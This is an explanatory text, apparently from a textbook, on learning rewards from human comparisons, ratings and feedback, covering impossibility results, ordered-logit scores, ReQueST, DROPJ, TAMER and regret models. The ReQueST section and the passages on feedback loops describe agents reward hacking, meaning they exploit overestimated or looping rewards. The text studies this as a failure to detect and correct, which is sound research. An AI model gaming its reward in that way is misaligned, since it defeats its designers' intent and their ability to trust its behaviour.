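A robot that can choose any route with certainty needs only the order of preferences, since it can take the top route. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the strength of the preferences can matter too. Suppose the path is closed to walkers, but a cart still runs along it. Half the time the cart takes the robot to the goal for the usual return of 3, and half the time it fails to start and the run ends at S with a return of 0. The cart's expected return is 1.5, so the robot should walk through the flowerbed for a return of 2. But if the flowerbed route had a return of only 1, the robot should take the cart, even though the order of the three outcomes would be the same.

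In general, take three outcomes $x$, $y$ and $z$, from best to worst. A gamble that gives $x$ with probability $p$ and $z$ otherwise is better than getting $y$ for certain when

$$p > \frac{G(y) - G(z)}{G(x) - G(z)}$$

Adding a constant to all the returns, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the right-hand side. The program can therefore make the choice without $\beta$, but the choice does depend on where $y$ lies between $x$ and $z$. For the robot, the threshold is 2/3. With the alternative utilities of 20.1, 7.4 and 1, it is about 1/3, and the cart becomes the better choice. Two models that fit the same comparisons perfectly can therefore lead to opposite actions.

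Knox and colleagues use a similar example to prove that errorless comparisons based on return can fail to identify the best policy. A safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if it is 9. People who compare the outcomes give the same answers in both cases, because they prefer the prize to 0 and 0 to −10. Skalse and colleagues likewise find that errorless comparisons are not sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment where people gave them, although most other kinds of feedback they study are.

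One solution is to ask people about the gambles directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a gamble as a lottery that assigns probabilities to consequences. A person could choose between the flowerbed route for certain and a lottery that gives the path with probability $p$ and staying put otherwise. Someone who never makes mistakes would reject the lottery at $p = 1/2$, accept it at 3/4, reject it at 5/8 and accept it at 11/16. These four answers show that the threshold lies between 0.625 and 0.688.

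Skalse and colleagues prove that errorless preferences over all such lotteries determine as much about the reward as Bradley–Terry comparisons of full trajectories with an unknown $\beta$. The proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that preferences over lotteries determine a utility function up to its zero point and unit. Lotteries therefore provide cardinal information even when the human makes no mistakes.

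Lottery comparisons rely on people ranking lotteries by expected return. Suppose someone chooses between the flowerbed and a lottery that gives the path with probability $p$ and staying put otherwise. If they dislike risk and accept the lottery only when $p$ exceeds 0.8, a program that takes the path's return as 3 and staying put as 0 would infer a return of 2.4 for the flowerbed instead of 2.

### An impossibility argument for language models

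Language models face a similar problem even when nothing about an individual response is random. Training changes a model's responses to many prompts at once, and an improvement on one prompt can make another response worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that choices between responses can't show which of these trade-offs are worthwhile. Their argument has four premises:

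1. The developer has a consistent preference between whole models. It is complete and transitive, and it satisfies the usual conditions for representing preferences over lotteries by expected utility.
2. The data consist of errorless choices between two responses to the same prompt.
3. Two preferences can agree about which response is better on every prompt and still disagree about which prompts matter most.
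4. Training may have to choose between models that are each better on different prompts.

Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the spelling of an answer to a different prompt. One developer cares more about the medical error, and another cares more about the spelling. Both agree that each correction is an improvement, so they produce identical data. Any training algorithm must then treat the two developers identically, and whichever model it selects will be wrong for one of them.

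Under the first premise, a model's total utility is a sum over prompts. Whitfill and Slocum derive this from the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, treating prompts like the outcomes of a gamble. In their example, one model's utility is higher than another's by 100 on a medical prompt and lower by 0.2 on each of two other prompts, so the first model is much better overall even though it loses two of the three comparisons.

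The second premise is essential because if the developer could compare the two models as wholes, one error-free answer would settle which to choose. Such a comparison is rarely practical. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks to decide between two full-sized chatbots.

The fourth premise is partly empirical, because a model that could give the best response to every prompt wouldn't need to make trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tested this using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Across 100 examples outside the training set, the average misfit fell, but for 27% of the examples it ended higher than it began. This shows that training makes trade-offs, but not that a different method would have to make the same ones.

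### Asking for the strength directly

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking how much a person would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, then fitting the reward model so that differences in reward match these amounts. They prove that with enough data this method selects the best available model for any preference that meets their conditions. The proof assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person.

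They prefer money to an ordinary rating scale because a rating of 1 out of 5 doesn't mean that something is a fifth as good as something rated 5. The same concern applies to graded choices such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats these grades as ordered categories instead of assuming numerical values for them.

Five labelers stated amounts of money for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, though nobody actually paid. They said this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing between the responses. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. This corrects for labelers who name larger sums in general, but it also removes any real difference in how much labelers care.

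The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the version of DPO that used the stated amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. Ordinal data therefore worked in most cases, as expected when the prompts are similarly important. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat inflated.

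In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the preferences. The method that received exact differences in reward achieved an average reward 50% higher than DPO, which received only the choices. This shows how much knowing the strength of preferences can help when it is measured perfectly, but people report strength much less precisely.

In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a model on the labelers' own answers. The cardinal method, which uses the stated amounts, predicted the preferred response 51.6% of the time, about as often as the method without amounts (51.1%). When they weighted each pair by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The cardinal method did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This is consistent with the method giving more weight to important differences, but they report no significance tests for this experiment.

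### How much ordinal data can cost

Zhao and colleagues ask how bad the result can be. They treat a language model as a collection of $m$ strategies and a rule that assigns each prompt to one of them. The model can't distinguish all prompts perfectly, so it sometimes has to use one strategy for many prompts. A perfectly reliable labeler compares the strategies' responses on every prompt.

They prove that, for any training algorithm, there are utilities for which the best attainable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$. This holds even if the utilities on each prompt add up to 1, so the result doesn't depend on some prompts having much larger totals than others.

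Comparisons that record only which strategy did better are most likely to undervalue strategies that are rarely the best but never very bad. Suppose a direct strategy scores 1 on nine problems and 0 on a tenth, while a careful one scores 0.95 on all ten. The careful strategy loses nine of the ten comparisons but has the higher total, 9.5 against 9. Zhao and colleagues think backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider its reasoning, is undervalued in this way. Backtracking can correct a solution that has gone wrong, but otherwise it only makes the answer longer.

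One test of this used 50 reasoning problems, each with two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stood in for a human labeler, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The experiment shows how comparisons can discourage a useful habit, but it doesn't establish that people have the same preference.

A small amount of cardinal data can greatly reduce the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which a number of cardinal queries proportional to $\log^2 m$ keeps the loss within a constant factor. In such a query, the labeler could estimate how large a particular difference is or flag an especially poor response.

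### Does noise provide the missing information?

Both impossibility results assume that labelers make no mistakes. Real labelers do make them, and how often they do can reveal the strength of a preference. This avoids both impossibility results if the usual Bradley–Terry model holds with the same $\beta$ for every prompt, because enough repeated comparisons then reveal all differences in reward within each prompt. An unknown constant remains for each prompt, but it affects every response to that prompt equally, so it can't change which model is best.

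Zhao and colleagues accept this but doubt that the condition holds. They prove that with the alternative formula, where choices depend on the ratio of utilities, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to $m$. This is because comparisons within a prompt now determine utilities only up to an unknown factor, instead of an unknown constant. Doubling the utility of every response to a medical prompt changes none of the choices but doubles the importance of that prompt.

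The same problem arises under the usual formula if $\beta$ varies between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people may almost always reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, although the stakes are very different. The result can be worse if the medical error is hard to spot. If people choose correctly 99% of the time for the spelling and 80% for the medicine, a program that uses one $\beta$ for both infers reward differences of 4.6 and 1.4. It then treats the spelling as about three times as important because the spelling mistake is easier to see.

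Whitfill and Slocum also offer less decisive evidence from their dataset. They observe that the stated amounts don't follow the logistic distribution they believe the Bradley–Terry model requires. But the model describes mistakes on a given pair and doesn't restrict how differences vary across pairs. They also found that a model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal, but a model trained on amounts has an inherent advantage in predicting them.

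### Disagreement between people

Neither impossibility result depends on disagreement between people. Whitfill and Slocum assume a single developer's preference, and Zhao and colleagues assume a labeler who is always right about one set of utilities. But disagreement is a further problem for the argument that noise in people's answers reveals the strength of their preferences, because pooled answers can look the same whether people make mistakes or have different preferences.

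Suppose 731 out of 1,000 people always prefer the path and the other 269 always prefer the flowerbed. The path wins 73.1% of the comparisons, so the program infers that it is better by 1. But here the frequency measures the size of the majority. If the majority prefers the path by only 0.1 and the minority prefers the flowerbed by 5, the flowerbed is better by about 1.3 on average, assuming that the two groups' returns are comparable.

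Asking the same person the same question again could help distinguish random mistakes from firm but different preferences, because only people who make random mistakes would sometimes change their answers. But someone who remembers their first answer might repeat it, which would make a mistake look like a firm preference.

The agreement rate between labelers isn't enough to tell whether they make errors or have different preferences. In Whitfill and Slocum's check, labelers agreed about 67% of the time. Two people would agree that often if they had the same preferences and each chose correctly 79% of the time, or if they always chose what they preferred but their preferences differed on about a third of the pairs.

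Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues use agreement between labelers, or the time a person takes to answer, as an indirect measure of preference strength. Quick answers often indicate strong preferences, but some people are faster than others and some questions take longer to read. *ResponseRank* therefore ranks comparisons by strength only within similar groups, such as answers from the same person. In simulations, it matched the standard method's performance using 61–83% of the data, although they assumed that stronger preferences produce faster answers. Agreement is a riskier signal when tastes differ, because a pair that divides labelers evenly would appear to involve a weak preference even if every labeler felt strongly.

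## What ratings of single states determine about a reward

Comparisons reveal how much better one option is only indirectly, through people's mistakes or through extra questions. Someone who rates a single state can give a number straight away. Assume that this number is the reward of the state shown. (A rater might report the state's value or an action's advantage instead, which would change what follows.)

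The robot's reward depends only on the square it enters, so the rating of a square is the reward for entering it. A rater who reports exact numbers gives −3 for A, −1 for B, −1 for C and 5 for G.

### Exact numbers

These four ratings determine all four unknown rewards, whereas unlimited comparisons of the complete routes gave only two equations. The rating of A alone rules out the flat reward, which would require +1 there. Each rating applies to one square, so credit assignment is no longer a problem.

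Skalse and colleagues prove that exact returns for all possible segments determine the reward of every possible step. This follows because a single step is a segment, and its return is its reward. Once someone has rated every step exactly, ratings of longer segments add no information about the reward. Exact ratings of steps also reveal potential shaping, because moving reward from one square to another changes the rating of both.

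This helps when the environment changes. If someone closes the goal, a robot that learned from exact ratings correctly stays at S, while a robot with the flat reward would go to C.

### What exact numbers leave open

The rating of one state gives no information about any other state. If nobody rates C, the path's return is $4 + R_C$, and the robot should prefer the path to the flowerbed only if $R_C$ is above −2. The unrated states are a mask in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but they can include a square that the robot crosses on every run.

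Comparisons of full routes have the opposite strength. They never isolate a square, but every square on a route affects its return. If unlimited comparisons show that the path beats the flowerbed by 1, and raters have scored A and B, then

$$R_C = 1 + R_A - R_B = 1 - 3 + 1 = -1$$

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that using two sources together leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't.

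Exact ratings also depend on the rater's scale. Suppose a rater reports $aR(s) + b$ instead of $R(s)$, where $a$ is positive. Multiplying by $a$ doesn't change which route is best, but $b$ adds a constant to every step, which can change the best route when routes differ in length. A rater who scores the goal G as 0 and marks the other states down from there might give −6 to B and C, and −8 to A. The flowerbed route then returns −8 and the path −12. The robot stays at S for a return of 0, although every rating was exact on the rater's scale.

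As with comparisons, including a stopped robot among the rated states solves the problem. This rater would give it −5, and subtracting that rating from every rating restores the true rewards.

The unit also matters when several people share the rating. Suppose one rater scores A, B and C correctly, and another, who uses units twice as large, scores the goal at 2.5. The flowerbed route then comes out at −0.5 and looks worse than staying put. If both people have rated the same two states, and those states have different rewards, their ratings are enough to convert one scale into the other.

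A third gap appears when the reward depends on how the robot reached a state. Suppose the robot can enter C through a gate, for a reward of −1, or by climbing over a fragile hedge, for a reward of −4. A picture of the robot standing in C may look the same either way, and a single rating can't represent both rewards. Skalse and colleagues note that an engineer can always make rewards depend only on states by adding states such as "in C, having climbed the hedge". But this helps a reward learner only if the rater can see which of these states the robot is in.

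Rahtz, Varma and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment where an agent eats apples by moving close to them (*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, 2022). An apple is visible in one frame and gone in the next, so no single frame shows that the agent has eaten it. The reward model had to recognise this event, so the researchers gave it stacks of five frames as input.

### Five-point scores

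People rarely give exact rewards and often give a score from 1 to 5 instead. Suppose a noiseless rater separates the five scores with cutpoints at −2, 0, 2 and 4. State A then gets a 1, B and C get a 2, and G gets a 5.

The simplest way to use these scores is to treat the middle one as zero and subtract 3 from each.

| Square | True reward | Score | Score minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 | −2 |
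| B | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| G | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The flowerbed route now returns −2 + 2 = 0, and the path returns −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. Their true returns are 2 and 3. Staying put also returns 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of its three options.

The subtraction happens to give the right values for B and C. But the top score covers everything above 4, so the goal's value comes out 3 too low, which lowers both routes equally. The bottom score covers everything below −2, so the flowerbed's value comes out 1 too high, which removes the path's advantage.

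Using the raw scores as rewards correctly ranks the path above the flowerbed route, by 9 to 6. But every square now adds a positive amount, which makes longer routes look better. If the path had four squares at −1 each instead of two, its true return would be 1, lower than the flowerbed route's 2. The raw scores would still favour the path, by 13 to 6.

A program that knows the cutpoints can convert each score into a range of rewards: A is below −2, B and C are between −2 and 0, and G is above 4. These ranges guarantee that the path is better than staying put, because its return must be above −2 − 2 + 4 = 0. They don't determine which route is better. Rewards of −2.1 for A, −1.5 for B and C, and 5 for G would produce the same scores, but the flowerbed route would then return 2.9 and the path only 2.

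### Learning the cutpoints from noisy scores

In practice, a program has to estimate the cutpoints as well as the rewards. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses the *ordered logit*, a standard statistical model for ordered answers. It applies the model to ratings of trajectories, but the model works the same way for states if a state's reward replaces a trajectory's return.

The model assumes that a rater perceives the reward with some random error and reports the score whose range contains the result. For $K$ scores there are $K - 1$ cutpoints, $\psi_1$ to $\psi_{K-1}$, in increasing order. Setting $\psi_0 = -\infty$ and $\psi_K = \infty$ leaves the lowest and highest scores open-ended. The probability of score $k$ is

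$$P(y = k \mid s) = F(\psi_k - R(s)) - F(\psi_{k-1} - R(s)), \qquad F(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

With the same four cutpoints as before, the robot's squares would receive these scores:

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | 22.2% | 4.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| B or C | 26.9% | 46.2% | 22.2% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| G | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 22.2% | 73.1% |

Baur and colleagues describe ratings as ordinal information without any indication of strength. This is true of a single score, or of scores from a rater who makes no errors. But under their formula, repeated scores also reveal distances, just as repeated comparisons do under the Bradley–Terry model. The formula implies that

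$$\log \frac{P(y \le k \mid s)}{P(y > k \mid s)} = \psi_k - R(s)$$

For $k = 1$, the left-hand side is $\log(0.731/0.269) = 1$ for A and −1 for B. The cutpoint is the same for both squares, so it cancels, and B's reward must be 2 higher than A's. By the same calculation, G's reward is 6 higher than B's. The program can also find the width of each score's range. For B, the left-hand side is −1 at the first cutpoint and 1 at the second, so the score of 2 covers a range 2 units wide.

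Baur and colleagues point out that the cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced. Someone may need to see a much larger improvement to raise a rating from 4 to 5 than from 2 to 3. A program that learns the cutpoints can correct for this and for the open-ended bottom score that caused the tie.

Learning the cutpoints can't determine the reward's zero point. Subtracting 2 from every reward and every cutpoint leaves $\psi_k - R(s)$ unchanged, so every percentage in the table stays the same. Comparisons of single steps also failed to exclude this lowered reward, which keeps the robot at S. To fix the constant, raters could score a stopped robot along with the squares. Alternatively, the designer could define one boundary, for example by telling raters that 3 or higher means "better than nothing happening". This sets $\psi_2$ to 0, as long as the raters follow the instruction.

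If the data don't fix the constant, some other part of the program does. Baur and colleagues' method starts from a prior (an assumption made before seeing any data) that the reward of each step follows a bell curve around 0. Combined with state scores and free cutpoints, such a prior would favour the constant that brings the average reward close to 0. This would be right for the robot, whose four rewards average 0, but the result would depend on which squares people rated. If they also scored four more flowerbeds at −3 each, the average would drop to −1.5, and the prior would tend to raise every reward by about that much. A path square would then seem worth 0.5, so a detour would look like a benefit.

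The rewards of very good and very bad states are also hard to measure. A second goal with a reward of 15 would get a score below 5 only about once in 60,000 ratings, so with any realistic amount of data it would look much like one with a reward of 50. Comparing the two goals would quickly show which is better, though not by how much.

### Good or bad

A verdict of good or bad is a score with two levels and one cutpoint, $\psi$. Under the same noise model, the probability of "good" is $F(R(s) - \psi)$. If $\psi$ is 0, this is the formula for comparing a single step with an empty segment. People would call A good 4.7% of the time, B and C 26.9% of the time, and G 99.3% of the time, and the program could recover each reward from these frequencies.

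Good-or-bad labels determine as much about the reward as five-point scores do if the cutpoint is known and the program gets unlimited noisy answers. The finer scale changes how many answers the program needs. If the cutpoint is unknown, both kinds of rating determine the reward only up to an added constant.

Without noise, the labels show only whether each reward is above or below the cutpoint. The robot's rater would call A, B and C bad and G good. These labels still rule out the flat reward, which would make every square good, but they don't show that the flowerbed is worse than the path squares.

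A program that turns labels into rewards usually gives every bad state the same number, $b$. If good states get $g$, the flowerbed route returns $b + g$ and the path returns $2b + g$. The path contains more bad states, so the robot wrongly chooses the flowerbed for any negative $b$, whatever the value of $g$.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe several ways to make such labels more informative or easier to collect. One method separates ordinary good and bad actions from actions that achieve the goal or make it unreachable, then assigns a number to each label. Others ask only whether a run ends in success. A third approach asks people to divide a recording into good and bad stretches, so a few marks on the timeline label many states and actions.

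Adding a label for danger can solve the robot's problem. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) use the labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe", and set the reward for each by hand. The rewards are 1, 0 and −10, respectively, in a navigation task, and 10, 0 and −1 in a car-racing game.

Suppose a rater labels the goal good, the path squares neutral and the flowerbed unsafe. With the navigation numbers, the path has a return of 1 and the flowerbed route has a return of −9. With the racing numbers, the returns are 10 and 9. The robot takes the path in both cases. But if someone closes the path, the robot stays at S under the navigation numbers and goes through the flowerbed under the racing numbers. Under the true rewards, it should go through the flowerbed, for a return of 2. Since the labels are identical, the robot's choice here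 depends on the numbers the engineer assigns to them.

Large penalties can also disrupt training. For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for falling off the edge of the arena. When they tried penalties of −5 and −10, training failed to converge.

### Filling in the states nobody rated

Nobody can rate every possible image from a robot's camera, so the reward model has to predict the missing ratings from those it has, usually by giving similar images similar rewards. This works if the differences that matter to people are visible in the rated examples.

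Suppose raters have scored thousands of images of the path and the goal but none of a flowerbed. A model that treats the flowerbed as another piece of ground might predict −1 for it. The flowerbed route then appears to return 4, better than the path's 3, so the robot walks through the flowers. More ratings of the path wouldn't correct this error.

Overestimated rewards are easier to notice than underestimated ones. The agent looks for high predicted rewards, so it will tend to seek out a state whose reward the model overestimates, and anyone watching can see the mistake. If the model underestimates a state's reward, the agent avoids that state, so the mistake can persist unnoticed.

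Kaufmann and colleagues report that most methods take their queries from the behaviour the agent produces during training. With these methods, people rate only states the agent has visited, so it has to enter a dangerous state before anyone can rate it. In the real world, this could mean driving a car off the road. Asking people about imagined states avoids the danger, if a program can produce images of those states that people can judge.

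### ReQueST

Reddy and colleagues' *reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization* (ReQueST) was an early way of doing this. It first learns two models from recorded behaviour without reward labels. One generates plausible starting states, and the other, a dynamics model, predicts the result of each action. Together they act as a simulator in which the agent can crash without consequences.

ReQueST then repeatedly generates a hypothetical trajectory, has a user label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and retrains the reward model on all the labels so far. Once the reward model is good enough, the agent uses it to plan its actions in the real environment.

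The choice of trajectory $\tau$ is an optimisation problem:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

The term $J(\tau)$ estimates how much the program would learn from labels on the trajectory, and $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned simulator. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two. If it is too low, the queries may show impossible scenes, and if it is too high, they show only ordinary ones.

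Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$:

- The highest predicted reward finds states that the model may be overestimating. An agent that exploited such an error would be reward hacking, and the user's labels can correct it before the agent acts.
- The lowest predicted reward finds states the model considers terrible. Some are truly unsafe, and others are harmless states that the agent would otherwise avoid without good reason.
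- The greatest uncertainty finds states on which several reward models, trained on the same labels, disagree.
- The greatest novelty finds states unlike any that the user has already labelled.

In the robot example, choosing states by novelty would lead to an early question about the flowerbed. The first version would also find the flowerbed if the model wrongly predicted a high reward there.

The experiments used a two-dimensional navigation task, a car-racing game with image inputs, and an image-classification task. Programs with access to the true reward simulated the users. ReQueST learned reward models that transferred better than those of earlier methods to environments where the agent started in different states. It also trained them to detect unsafe states without putting the agent in danger, and it corrected reward hacking before the agent acted in the real environment. The invented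 queries helped by covering states that ordinary behaviour rarely reached. They brought no gain when training and testing used the same starting states, because the agent didn't need that coverage.

Simulated users always give the correct label, even for blurred or odd images. The experiments therefore test whether the method finds the right states to ask about, but not whether people could label those states correctly.

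### From simulated users to people

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with paid contractors in a more realistic world. Their agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the task, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena, and in another it had to avoid touching certain blocks.

Contractors explored the arena safely for 160 person-hours to supply data for the simulator. One contractor then spent 10 hours on *reward sketches*, drawing a curve between −1 and 1 over each short clip to show the reward at every moment. This produced about 25,000 reward values. The first 500 sketches covered trajectories with random actions, and another 200 covered trajectories that the program had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

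Training the agent produced 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training a standard reinforcement learning agent. Most of the remaining events were accidents the contractors had while exploring. In the arena with open edges, the agent ate two of the three apples on average.

Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the procedure after deleting every exploratory run that contained an accident. The agent's safety in testing didn't change significantly, although its simulator had never been trained on a fall. Raters were told to sketch negative rewards close to an edge as well as beyond it, which helps explain this result. Ratings of nearby states can therefore protect an agent from a state no rater has seen, if the danger has visible warning signs.

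The same instructions called for rewards that rise as the agent approaches an apple, but an agent that maximises such a reward would stand next to the apple forever. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written bonus of 100. The agent receives it when the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then falls to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, which usually means the agent has eaten the apple. The ratings provided a measure of closeness that would be hard to program, but the engineers still had to define the goal.

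Later work has kept the learned simulator but changed what the user is asked. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object that ReQueST makes the user wait while it optimises each new batch of queries, which becomes too slow for complex tasks with long segments. In their method, DROPJ, the user instead plays in the simulator for a few minutes and is free to crash. The program cuts these runs into segments and asks the user to compare pairs of them. In their tests with real users, comparisons led to better driving than other kinds of feedback collected in the simulator.

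DROPJ still includes an absolute judgment, because the user also labels each segment as safe or unsafe. The program uses this label to set how strongly the reward model should favour the chosen segment. In an example with one safety label, the target probability is 1 if the rejected option is unsafe and 0.75 if the user simply prefers the other one. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in return of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. No finite difference corresponds to a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the two returns apart. The user identifies what is dangerous, but the engineer decides how much the danger counts, as with ReQueST's −10 for unsafe states.

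## Whether people judge reward, value or regret

So far, a rating of a state has meant the reward for entering it, and a comparison of two segments has meant a comparison of their returns. But people may be judging something else. Someone who rates states by their value gives the flowerbed A a 5 and B a 4, while someone who rates them by their reward gives A −3 and B −1. They disagree about which square is better, although both want the same thing from the robot and neither has made a mistake.

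The program sees only the numbers, and what it should infer from them depends on which quantity the person judged.

### Ratings of prospects

Suppose a person rates each square by its value under the best policy, written $V^*$. The ratings are 3 for S, 5 for A, 4 for B, 5 for C, and 0 for G, where the run is over. A program that knows what these numbers mean can work back to the rewards. Along the best route, the value of a square equals the reward for the next step plus the value of the next square, so

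$$R_B = V^*(S) - V^*(B) = 3 - 4 = -1$$

In the same way, $R_C = 4 - 5 = -1$ and $R_G = 5 - 0 = 5$. The ratings also rule out the flat reward of +1 per square, under which A would have a value of 1.

The flowerbed isn't on the best route, so the program gets only an inequality. Going through A can't be better than the best route, so $R_A + 5 \le 3$, or $R_A \le -2$. Both the true reward of −3 and a reward of −100 satisfy this. The difference doesn't matter until someone closes the path. The robot should then go through the flowerbed if $R_A$ is −3 and stay at S if it is −100.

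The calculation also depends on knowing which route is best. The same five ratings would fit a world where the flowerbed route is best, with $R_A$ exactly −2 and $R_B$ anywhere at or below −1. The robot can't settle this by walking to the neighbouring square with the higher rating, because that square is A, and a square's value doesn't include the penalty for entering it.

A program that treats these values as rewards makes a worse mistake. On the original map it happens to choose the right route, because the path appears to return 4 + 5 + 0 = 9 and the flowerbed route only 5. But suppose the robot could step back from C to B. Under the true rewards, each trip back and forth lowers the return by 2, so the best policy and all the values stay the same. Under the misread ratings, each trip earns 9 and entering the goal earns nothing, so the robot would walk between B and C forever.

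The opposite mistake is to treat the rewards someone reports as the full worth of each step. Then −1 for the path and −3 for the flowerbed both look worse than 0 for staying put, so the robot never leaves S.

### Praise and punishment

A trainer who watches the robot move may be judging its decisions, which corresponds to advantage. The table lists what an accurate person would report for each step under four interpretations. The last column assumes the robot still chooses between the routes at S by tossing a coin.

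| Step | Reward | Value of the square entered | Advantage under the best policy | Advantage under the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | −3 | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| S to B | −1 | 4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B to C | −1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C to G, or A to G | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying at S | 0 | – | −3 | −2.5 |

Advantages already take the future into account, so a robot that knows them can pick the action with the highest advantage in each square without looking ahead. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, works this way. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction, without adding up feedback over time. A robot that chooses this way wouldn't get stuck between B and C as long as the trainer gives lower feedback for stepping back than for going on to the goal.

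Advantage also depends on which policy the trainer has in mind. If the robot always goes through the flowerbed, that step has an advantage of 0, because it is no worse than usual. The advantage falls to −0.5 when the robot chooses each route half the time, and to −1 once it has learned to always take the path. A trainer who judges against the robot's current habits would therefore criticise the same step more harshly as the robot improves.

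MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that whether trainers responded positively or negatively to a decision depended partly on the learner's current policy. A program that pools feedback from early and late in training, as if it measured something fixed, would therefore combine judgments made relative to different policies. The paper's algorithm, COACH, treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage under the current policy and immediately uses it to make the action more or less likely.

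*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people use feedback to reinforce behaviour or to communicate. People using it as reinforcement should choose rewards that lead a reward-maximising learner to the right behaviour, while people using it to communicate should praise correct actions and expect the learner to understand. Three sets of experiments favoured communication. People's feedback often created loops with a positive total reward, which a reward-maximising learner could repeat instead of finishing the task. In the robot's case, a trainer might give +1 for moving from B to C and −0.5 for moving back. Each loop then earns 0.5, even though the trainer correctly rewarded the right step and punished the wrong one.

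Advantage under the best policy is never positive, but such feedback can be, so it isn't that kind of advantage either. Choosing the action with the best feedback still works, but adding up the feedback doesn't.

### Return and regret in comparisons

The same problem arises when people compare segments. The usual model assumes that they judge return, whereas Knox and colleagues propose that they judge regret. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

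$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[G(\sigma) + V^*(s_n)\right]$$

This is the best return available at the start, minus what the agent collected and what it could still collect at the end. The regret model puts this quantity in place of return in the Bradley–Terry formula and reverses the sign. With $\beta = 1$,

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = F\left(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\right)$$

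where $F$ is the logistic function.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a goal. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both segments have a return of −2, so the return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. Knox and colleagues also describe a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that ends before the crash, and another of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The return model favours the first clip because the car hasn't hit anything by the time the clip ends.

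When outcomes involve chance, the formula above measures luck as well as the quality of decisions. The general definition of regret excludes luck by summing advantages. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues treat the formula above, with its sign reversed, as a third model called the *change in expected return*.

The three models differ for the robot with the unreliable cart, where the path is closed to walkers and the cart reaches the goal half the time. The best policy is to walk through the flowerbed, so the value of S is 2.

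| What the clip shows | Return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot walks through the flowerbed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The cart reaches the goal | 3 | +1 | 0.5 |
| The cart fails to start | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |

Someone who judges outcomes would choose the successful cart ride over the flowerbed 73% of the time, under either of the first two models. The figure drops to 38% for someone who judges decisions, because taking the cart was a mistake that happened to turn out well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can answer either way, depending on the experimenter's instructions.

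### What a learner can identify under each model

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to find the best policies. With such comparisons for every pair of segments of some fixed length, any reward and discount factor that fit the answers lead to the same best policies as the true reward and discount factor.

The proof relies on the fact that a segment's regret is 0 if all its actions are optimal and positive otherwise. The segments that people rank highest are therefore exactly the optimal ones. Together, these segments contain every optimal action in every state, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal. The proof needs only the order of the segments, so it works even if people's choices contain no noise.

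Return has no such fixed point, and Knox and colleagues show three ways that comparisons based on return can fail to identify the best policies.

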